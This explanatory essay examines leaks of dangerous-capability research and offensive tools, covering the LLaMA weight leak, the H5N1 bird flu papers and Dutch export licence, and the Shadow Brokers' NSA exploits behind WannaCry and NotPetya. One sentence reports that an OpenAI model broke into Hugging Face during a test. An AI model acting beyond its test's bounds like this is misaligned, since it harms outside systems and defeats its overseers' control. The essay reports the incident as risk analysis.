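# What follows when dangerous-capability research and offensive tools leak

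## What counts as a leak, and what can follow from one

Some organisations make or study dangerous things on purpose. Intelligence agencies and security companies write software that breaks into computers. Virologists alter pathogens to learn which changes would help them spread, and AI developers test whether their models could help somebody run a cyberattack or build a weapon. The usual aim is protection, since it is hard to defend against an attack that no defender has tried. But the results sometimes reach people who would use them to do harm.

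A leak, in the broad sense, is any event in which dangerous-capability research or an offensive tool reaches people or computers that its holder, or the authorities over that holder, did not intend. Both a burglary and a journal article can qualify. Cases range from the bird flu studies of 2011 to the 2026 exposure of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. The damage also varies widely, depending mostly on whether anyone can undo the exposure and how much it adds to what attackers could already do.

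### The vocabulary

Offensive tooling is software, or a method, for breaking into, spying on or damaging computer systems. Criminals use it, and so do penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own networks and report the weaknesses. It is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both protection and harm. Much of virology is also dual-use, as is an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software.

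An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit. A patch is the maker's repair for a flaw, and it protects a machine only once somebody installs it. A zero-day is a flaw for which the maker has issued no patch, usually because it does not know the flaw exists. The glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards agency, is narrower and covers only attacks on previously unknown flaws. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about leaks, because a machine's owner is just as defenceless when the maker knows about the flaw but has not yet fixed it.

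Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix is out or a deadline has passed. The software company Red Hat uses the term "vulnerability window" for the time between the publication of a flaw and the arrival of a fix or workaround. Coordinated disclosure is meant to ensure that a fix is available when the flaw is published, so that the window lasts only as long as it takes to install the patch.

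A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer. A developer that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can add safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters, and monitoring of what users do. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that makes these safeguards fail. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, seriously harmful tasks. Testers may turn the safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers report the results in a system card, which they publish with the model.

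### Five things that can get out

A working tool is a file that runs, and nobody can recall it once strangers have copied it. If the tool depends on a software flaw, the software's maker can patch the flaw, making every copy useless against machines that install the patch. Model weights are also a tool, but they can't be countered this way because the capability is in the file itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, says such models have "no undo button." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, describes the remaining options. Hosting sites can take copies down, which hinders casual users but does little to stop anyone determined. The developer of a closed model can push a correction to every user at once, whereas the developer of a downloadable model has to hope that people adopt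 it.

Access to a system is the easiest exposure to end. If an outsider gets a password, or an account on a restricted AI model, the holder can revoke it. Revoking it doesn't undo what the outsider has already done, and if they copied a tool, the holder has the problem described in the previous paragraph.

A method is a description of how to do something, and people who have read it will not forget it. It is less immediately useful than a tool, because the reader still needs skill and often equipment. How long it stays useful depends on the field. A patch can make a hacking method useless, and a developer can retrain a model to resist a known jailbreak and possibly close variants of it. A laboratory method for changing a virus does not become obsolete in this way.

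Test results can also leak, such as the share of simulated attacks that a model completed. No one can withdraw a published result, though it matters less as newer models arrive. Attackers can learn from it which model is worth using, and defenders can learn what to prepare for, so it is less obvious than with a tool whether the leak does more harm than good.

Leaking only the fact that a capability exists reveals the least, but it can't be undone either. It can still help others develop the capability, because people who know it is possible will keep funding attempts they would otherwise have dropped. The size of this effect is very hard to measure. Keeping the fact secret also does harm, because regulators and potential victims cannot prepare for something they have never heard of.

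### The LLaMA weights

LLaMA is the standard example of a leaked file that nobody could take back. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced this text-generating AI model in February 2023 and, CyberScoop reported, offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Within days or weeks, a link to the full model was on the anonymous message board 4chan. The copies spread by BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' machines, so Meta had no central copy to remove. Someone also filed a request to add the link to Meta's public code page. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

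In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), they gave him nine days to explain what risk assessment Meta had made before the release, how many researchers it had approved and how, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own servers instead. The senators granted that open models help outside researchers find faults and help keep the market open. But they complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and had built in almost no protection. They wrote that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from somebody's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote one.

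The letter gives little evidence of actual misuse. Three months after the leak, the senators cited people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew over wrong and troubling answers. They said the full scope of abuse remained to be seen. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. That seems half right, because the absence is decent evidence about models of LLaMA's strength but poor evidence about much stronger ones.

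Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science, as VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported. Six weeks after the letter, it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that openness is safer because thousands of outsiders can stress-test a model and help fix what they find. This is a good argument about the next version, but it does little about the copies people had already downloaded, which were what worried the senators. The US government did not act on that worry either, at least at first. A 2024 government report, summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act later.

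Meta afterwards went back to closed models for a while, as Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* recounts, and returned to open weights in August 2026. In October it announced a model with 816 billion parameters, against 65 billion for the 2023 LLaMA, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This time the company says that it added extra safety training and applied written release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). That is a clear change from 2023, but Meta wrote the criteria itself and is the source for the claim that it applied them. US officials have told developers that they will not put open-weight models through voluntary safety tests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

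### How material gets out

A tool can leak through theft, which its holder may not notice for months. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of AI weights as of December 2025, although they judged that security at some developers might not stop a sophisticated attacker. An insider can also leak a tool using access the holder has already granted. LLaMA probably counts as an insider leak, if "insider" can include an outside researcher with permission to download it.

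Carelessness can also cause leaks. In a misconfiguration, somebody leaves a folder or a server open to the internet by mistake, and the first to find it may be a journalist, a search engine or a thief. A supplier can lose material that a customer entrusted to it, and the customer then depends on the supplier to notice the loss and admit it.

Deliberate publication differs from the other cases because the holder wants the material released, while a government, a funder or the rest of the field thinks it should have been withheld. At least everyone learns of it at the same time. A test can also reach systems outside the test, as when an OpenAI model broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026. Harm can then occur without any outsider obtaining the tool.

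### Who pays

The worst harm can fall on people who had no part in the decision to build the tool, such as the owners of machines that attackers break into, the customers whose data those machines hold, and the targets of scams. They often have no one to seek compensation from. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be held responsible when a stranger modifies an open-weight model to do damage, and when liability is unclear, victims tend to bear the losses.

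A leak can damage the reputation of the organisation that lost the material, but less reliably than one might expect, because it can also show how good the material was. Meta said in its Llama 2 announcement that it had received more than 100,000 requests from researchers for the first LLaMA, which suggests that the leak of that model did not ruin its reputation. The effect on contracts is more serious, especially for a company that sells hacking tools, because secrecy is a large part of its product. Once a leak leads to a patch, the company's customers have paid for something that no longer works, and they may also discover that their own operations have become visible.

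Regulation and prosecution affect more parties than the other consequences do. Criminal law applies to whoever stole the material or passed it on, while new rules apply to the holder and its competitors, including those that guarded their work well. This group also includes export controls, which legally restrict passing goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Because these controls can cover knowledge, a government may be able to apply them to a scientific paper or a foreign customer's login as well as to a shipment.

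Reputation, contracts and law give a legitimate holder reasons to be careful. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone who steals an AI model's weights faces none of these restraints. The legitimate holder decides how much to spend on security, but strangers carry much of the risk, so the holder will tend to spend less than they would like.

### Added capability

Added capability is what a leak lets somebody do beyond what they could already do with tools and knowledge available elsewhere. It is the useful quantity for judging the size of the harm, which none of the above establishes. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the closely related increase in danger.

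In an invented example, a million machines run the same flawed program, and an exploit for the flaw leaks. Attackers who have the exploit get into 10% of unpatched machines; the rest have other defences or are never attacked. Without the leaked exploit, the attackers' success rate depends on the date. Before there is a patch, they use other methods and get into 1% of unpatched machines. Once the patch is out, skilled attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, and some build their own exploits, so the rate rises to 4%. Much later, when 98% of machines have the patch, home-made exploits are common and the rate is 9%.

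| When the exploit leaks | Unpatched machines | Break-ins with the leaked exploit | Break-ins without it | Added by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Half of the machines patched | 500,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 98% of the machines patched | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

The last column is the number of machines times the unpatched share times the difference between the two success rates. Between the first row and the last, the unpatched share falls by a factor of 50 and the difference in success rates falls from nine percentage points to one, so the same file becomes 450 times less harmful. Either factor can eliminate the added harm by itself. For example, if every attacker already had an equally good exploit, the leak would add nothing even if no machine were patched.

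"Every attacker" is a strong condition. Even if a spy agency has held an exploit for years, publishing it can still help criminals a great deal if they had nothing like it. This is why EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency exploit that became public in 2017, matters so much to this subject. The example also treats all machines alike. The last 2% may include hospital equipment that nobody dares to switch off for an update, and 200 break-ins there could be worse than several thousand elsewhere.

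The same reasoning applies to LLaMA. Anyone could lawfully download its successor from 18 July 2023, so the leaked copy can have made much difference only before then, a period of less than five months. But comparing each release only with what is already out can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound, because every release raises the baseline for judging the next. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the existing risk, each step looks tolerable, but the total risk rises by 63%.

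## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A laboratory method for changing a virus can't be patched like a software flaw, so anyone who wants to contain it has to act before publication. The US government's biosecurity advisers tried to do this in late 2011 with two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Four months later, the government agreed that both papers could be published.

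### The experiments and the board's two decisions

Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin led the two groups. Both had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. Each group altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu strain, killed none of the ferrets, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. Fouchier's virus was closer to natural H5N1, and most of the later argument was about his paper.

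The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that could be used to cause harm, but it cannot forbid publication. In December 2011 its members unanimously recommended that *Science*, which had Fouchier's paper, and *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's, print the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board thought the general finding was important because it showed that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but feared that somebody could use the details to make an airborne strain.

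In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting of experts to discuss the papers. The experts preferred to wait and publish the papers in full rather than publish shortened versions quickly. The authors presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, once he had made some scientific clarifications.

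The majority's main reason was that the revised papers would not enable a reader to do harm soon. As they understood the data, the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New, non-public information about H5N1 in the wild also persuaded them that knowing the specific mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains. And they worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding health information, which could damage cooperation on flu.

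The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They were less worried about Kawaoka's, because he had used less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones and surveillance at the time was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The two sides read the same manuscript but disagreed about whether the airborne virus was still as dangerous as its parent. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that the revision clarified that Fouchier's airborne viruses had not been lethal to the ferrets. The dissenters thought the altered viruses still looked as pathogenic as the original strain, which is known to be very dangerous to people. The ferret results can't settle this, since ferrets are only a rough guide to human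 disease. Outsiders also can't easily judge the majority's reasoning, because some of the information behind it was secret.

Even the majority advised Fouchier not to add anything that would help a reader build a virus with both properties, and said that such material would need a new decision. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

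### Why redaction failed

Under the December plan, health officials and researchers with a real need were still supposed to be able to get the full text, but no system existed for giving it to them. H5N1 was circulating in several countries, so many of these people worked outside the United States. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check them, send the text securely and trust them not to pass it on. NSABB noted that many of the difficulties were legal. In March it was still asking the government to build such a system, for use with later papers.

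Export rules were one of the legal difficulties. US rules generally exempt research that its authors publish or intend to publish. If a journal cut the methods, the exemption might no longer cover them, and an American university could need a licence to send them to a laboratory abroad. Freedom-of-information law created the opposite problem, because a federal agency with a full copy might have to give it to anyone who asked.

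Some of the information was also already public. Fouchier had announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice, and both groups had used techniques that other virologists knew well. Withholding the exact steps could still have slowed somebody down, but by less than if nobody had heard of the result. AI developers have an advantage here, because they can choose what to redact from the results of dangerous-capability tests before they present anything.

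The board concluded that the manuscript stage is a bad time to start looking for these problems. It wanted funders and institutions to look for them before the research began, and most of the later US rules were intended to make that happen.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise, according to slides from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2021). Officials believed an export licence was the only instrument they had. European law controls the export of dual-use goods and know-how, and the officials treated sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, as an export. No European government had before required a permit to submit a scientific paper to an international journal.

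Fouchier first planned to publish without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine if he did, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported. He applied for the licence under protest. The government granted it in April 2012, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on the 27th, and *Science* published the paper in June.

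Erasmus Medical Center nevertheless went to court to get rid of the requirement. The rule covers applied research in the life sciences and exempts fundamental research, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier's paper is hard to classify because it contained both findings on how a virus could evolve, which sound fundamental, and a working method for making an airborne strain, which sounds applied.

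On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. The ruling meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit before publication, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in 2015, on 22 June according to UNODA or 15 July according to Arms Control Law. The appeal judges reasoned that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it.

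The appeal removed the only ruling in favour of the licence requirement without finding the requirement unlawful. The government could still demand a licence from the next virologist, who could still challenge it. Fouchier himself lost fairly little, since he published within two months of getting the licence. Other scientists objected more to the principle, which they saw as censorship. In 2026, export controls also affected an AI model, Claude Fable 5.

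### US rules since 2012

In January 2012 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary halt to experiments like these. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year, until January 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the government issued its first dual-use policy. The policy required federal funders to look for dual-use problems when they reviewed a project and while the work went on. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other institutions similar duties.

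A stricter measure followed in October 2014, when the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. These experiments give a pathogen a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. The decision was prompted by a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer, one of which may have exposed staff to live anthrax. By then the worry was as much about escapes as about publication. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review for grants that would make viruses more dangerous, as reported in The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

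In May 2024 the White House put more experiments under special review because of the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The change therefore can't be attributed to the bird flu papers alone. People who usually disagreed liked the new policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus and complained mainly about its secrecy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist, also welcomed it, but said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

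The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. The order also suspended federally funded projects that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new policy passed that year without a replacement. A geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH told the magazine that this was very disappointing.

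The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. Earlier rules mostly required extra review, whereas this one bans federal funding for a category of work. The ban covers experiments that meet two conditions. First, the experiment must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or resistant to vaccines and drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. Second, the experiment must be capable of causing serious harm to society. Dangerous information can count towards that harm, so a project could in principle be denied funding partly because of what its paper would reveal.

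If it is unclear whether a project meets the definition, a single new review body must examine it before an agency funds it. Researchers who discover midway that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The ban has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that take federal life sciences money must report such work every year. Nor does it cover purely computational studies, unless they involve a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. On publication, the subject of the original dispute, the policy directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Its listed safeguards for projects that need review include telling journals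 about the work before submitting a paper. But it only suggests that journals consider stricter review, and it does not set up the controlled-access system that NSABB called essential in 2012.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, thinks the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as he wrote in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). That seems right, since both groups made a virus more transmissible between mammals. It is much less clear what else the ban covers. Lipsitch, who has publicly called for stricter rules, said officials could apply the new policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall, who had applauded the 2024 version, said the new one was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

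The suspensions partly support her view. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 40 projects that were suspended in 2025 and remain so under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others are antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. If those descriptions are fair, much of the burden falls on people who had nothing to do with airborne flu.

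NIH told researchers in July, in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that these projects stay paused until it sets its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 90 days (until 18 October 2026) to create the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance, though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. How the ban affects researchers in practice depends on that guidance.

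### The arguments for publishing and for withholding

Better surveillance is probably the strongest reason to publish. If laboratories know which changes help H5N1 spread between mammals, they can look for them in samples from birds, farm animals and patients, and health officials can respond sooner. The dissenters on the board made a good point in reply, that the virus may adapt through different mutations in nature and a short list of famous ones could distract people from those that matter. They also argued that surveillance was too slow, but this objection is weaker now than in 2012 because genetic sequencing has become much faster and cheaper.

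The vaccine argument is weaker. The data may help governments decide which strains to prepare for and how much vaccine to stockpile. But a vaccine works best when it matches the strain that is spreading, and nobody can tell in advance from a laboratory virus which strain that will be.

Publication also lets other scientists check the work, since a laboratory cannot repeat an experiment without the methods. An error in a paper like this could mislead health agencies for years. There was no lawful way to share the full text with only a few trusted laboratories, which could otherwise have done the checking.

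Opponents of publication fear misuse. Supporters reply that the techniques were already familiar, and that anyone able to follow the methods could probably have worked them out. How much the paper would help depends on who reads it. An advanced state laboratory would gain little from it, and an amateur could not use it. The main concern is groups in between, which are skilled enough to follow the steps but would not have found them alone. Nobody has a good count of such groups, which may be why the board split 12 to 6 over the paper.

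Redacting a paper does not reduce the risk of the virus accidentally escaping from a laboratory that already has it, so that risk is mainly a reason not to do the experiment. Publication adds to the risk only if it leads more laboratories to repeat the work. NSABB found that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions. In response to the 2026 ban, the American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

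The strength of this reply depends on how often safe facilities fail. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one high-containment laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Fouchier's estimate was lower by many orders of magnitude, largely because he counted the specific precautions at his laboratory instead of using the record of laboratories in general. His approach makes sense for Rotterdam, but the general record seems the better guide for a published method that any laboratory could take up.

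### Benefit and misuse since publication

Nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions of 2011, but it isn't very strong. Few groups try to make biological weapons, a failed attempt might never become known, and pauses and funding rules have limited how many laboratories do this kind of research. Even a pandemic risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would most likely have produced no pandemic by now.

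The benefits are real but hard to measure. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled an inventory of H5N1 mutations to help laboratories interpret sequenced samples. Since H5N1 reached American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists have checked viruses from cows and farm workers for changes linked to spread among mammals. The two papers added to the list of changes to check for. But virologists knew about some of those changes before 2011, and none of this shows that the papers led anyone to stop an outbreak they would otherwise have missed.

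## The NSA hacking tools published in 2016 and 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting the US government's hacking tools on the internet, unedited. The government had no chance to debate their release, as it had for months with the bird flu papers before anybody could read them in full. The tools came from what security researchers call the Equation Group, almost certainly a team of hackers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that spies on foreign communications. Within a year other people had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record.

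### From the first post to the patch

The first post, on 13 August 2016, contained a sample of the tools and announced an auction for the rest. The sample tools were for breaking into firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. They were about three years old, but they included an exploit for a flaw in Cisco equipment that the public, and apparently Cisco, did not know about. People soon adapted this exploit to newer Cisco products, according to De Tomas Colatin in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. By September attackers were using the leaked material against some of Cisco's customers.

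The NSA may have had years to warn Cisco. Reuters reported that September that someone working for the agency had left tools on a remote computer around 2013 and had soon admitted it. The agency then watched for anyone else using them. Because it saw no foreign spies or criminals doing so against American or allied targets, it decided that it did not have to tell the manufacturers. This account came from unnamed people and may be incomplete. If it is right, the decision to keep quiet turned out to be a mistake.

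The group could not get the price it wanted at auction, as the security company mnemonic (2017) noted. In January 2017 it posted screenshots listing some of its Windows tools by their code names. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, reads the screenshots as a notice to the NSA that those tools could become public at any time. Microsoft cancelled its regular monthly patches in February, and on 14 March it released a patch for several Windows flaws, including the one behind a tool called EternalBlue. Nobody had published details of these flaws, so Russo infers that the NSA had told Microsoft about them. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, also wrote that the agency had warned the company. Former officials told The Washington Post that by then the NSA had been using EternalBlue for more than five years.

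On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools for anybody to download.

| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | First post, with firewall tools | |
| January 2017 | Screenshots of the Windows tools | |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft's patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | Release of EternalBlue and other Windows tools | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 |

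### What the tools let people do

EternalBlue let an attacker run any software on an unpatched Windows computer over a network, without a password and without anyone at the other end clicking on anything. This made it well suited to a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The same release included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that gave an attacker a hidden way to send more software to a machine after breaking in.

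The first large wave of attacks using these tools came on 21 April, a week after the release, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017). Check Point, a security company, reported that more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries had DoublePulsar on them before WannaCry began, but did not explain how it arrived at that number. It could not tell whether one attacker or many had installed DoublePulsar.

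Other counts are lower, such as the one of just over 200,000 that circulated on 24 April. Timing probably accounts for much of the gap, because infections were rising quickly. Restarting a machine also removed DoublePulsar, so the total number of machines infected must be larger than the number infected on any one day. Internet scans miss machines behind a firewall and can count a machine twice if its address changes. A cautious estimate is that DoublePulsar reached hundreds of thousands of machines.

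WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It used EternalBlue to spread as a worm, and Fortune (2017) cited reports that it had locked over 200,000 computers. That number is not comparable with Check Point's, which counts machines with a backdoor, although many machines had both problems. The total would have been higher, but Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found that the program checked a particular web address before running. He registered the address within hours, and most copies stopped. The attackers collected only around $140,000 in ransom. The US government blamed North Korea in December 2017.

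NotPetya looked like ransomware too, but its victims could not recover their files by paying. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. It then spread through company networks to offices in other countries. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

### The damage and who paid for it

Both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). This is the usual view, but the totals are rough. The best-known figure for WannaCry, $4 billion, came from Cyence, a company that models computer risks for insurers. Cyence made the estimate within days of the attack, and it covered potential losses, including lost business. Others at the time expected losses in the hundreds of millions.

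The usual figure for NotPetya is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The White House did not publish its method. Wired also listed losses for six large companies:

| Company | Business | Loss from NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | $400 million |
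| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $129 million |

These add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the White House total consists of losses that are much harder to check. Ukrainian businesses and public bodies must have suffered some of those losses, as must firms that never reported a figure.

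Estimates of what WannaCry cost England's National Health Service vary with the method used. The attack disrupted about a third of the service's hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, estimated that they cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. About £19 million of this was for lost care, on the assumption that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week, and nearly all the rest was for computer work afterwards. Researchers at Imperial College London compared hospitals' activity records with those of normal weeks and found £5.9 million of lost activity at the infected hospitals, and no rise in deaths. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from the computer work, which the Imperial figure leaves out.

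No victim is known to have recovered anything from the NSA. Some companies claimed their NotPetya losses from insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. Mondelez sued over a $100 million claim and settled in 2022. Merck claimed $1.4 billion. A New Jersey appeal court ruled in its favour in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

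Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017) cites current and former officials who told The New York Times that the disclosures had been catastrophic for the agency. They made its tools worthless to it and damaged its reputation for keeping secrets. The NSA did not publicly confirm that it had lost the tools, so outsiders had to work out for themselves what was missing. By contrast, the security company FireEye announced a theft of its own tools in 2020.

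### How much of this the leak caused

Microsoft released a patch for EternalBlue a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The patch blocked the main way WannaCry spread that May. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's chief legal officer, Brad Smith, wrote that customers could not protect themselves without updating their systems, but he granted that updating is a serious practical problem for many of them. This is plausible for hospitals, whose equipment may stop working after a change. Still, most of the infected health service machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft was supporting and had patched.

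There is unusually good evidence that the leak created much of the danger, although skilled attackers could also have built an exploit by studying the patch. An earlier version of WannaCry, in circulation from February 2017, spread with stolen passwords rather than EternalBlue, and researchers found it at only a handful of organisations. The version with EternalBlue infected hundreds of thousands of computers in a few days. The attackers may also have made other improvements or tried harder the second time, but EternalBlue is the obvious explanation for a difference of that size, and they had apparently not managed to build anything like it in the month after the patch.

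The leak's role in NotPetya is much less clear. NotPetya got into organisations through the accounting software, which had nothing to do with the NSA. Once inside, it spread using the leaked tools, but also by collecting passwords from infected machines and using them to log in to others. The stolen passwords worked even on patched machines. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many infections came from each method, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole $10 billion in damage to the leak. A military hacking unit with access to the accounting software would probably have done great damage in Ukraine anyway. The leaked exploits may have mattered more for how far NotPetya spread.

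Others also had some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a spying group of that name, which Axios calls China-linked. The group used its own variant of DoublePulsar from 31 March 2016, first on a target in Hong Kong and an hour later on an educational institution in Belgium. It installed the variant using two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. The NSA had exploits for one, which Microsoft patched in March 2017. Symantec found the other and reported it in September 2018.

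Nobody knows how Buckeye got the NSA's software. Symantec, another security company, thinks the group may have watched an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from the network traffic. It considers a badly secured server or an insider leak less likely. If the first explanation is right, even perfect security at the NSA's offices would not have kept the tools from Buckeye, because each use of a tool gave the target a chance to copy it.

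Buckeye's earlier use of the tools does little to reduce the Shadow Brokers' blame for the later attacks. Symantec saw the group use them on only a few targets, apparently to steal information, and did not see it use EternalBlue. The Shadow Brokers made the tools available to everyone else. But the case weakens the NSA's reasons for keeping the flaws secret, since a rival was already using at least one of them to spy on others.

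### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a US agency finds a flaw in software, it can report the flaw to the maker or keep it for spying. The government is supposed to decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The process dates from 2010, but for years the public knew little about it beyond a few official statements and a heavily censored document. The White House published an unclassified charter on 15 November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release to general calls for openness and to criticism over attacks that had allegedly used flaws the government withheld.

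Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which alerts the other members. They have five working days to say whether they have a stake in it and then try to agree on what to do. Disputes go to a board that meets monthly. It includes the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, as well as the CIA, the White House budget office and the Director of National Intelligence. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tries to tell the maker within seven working days.

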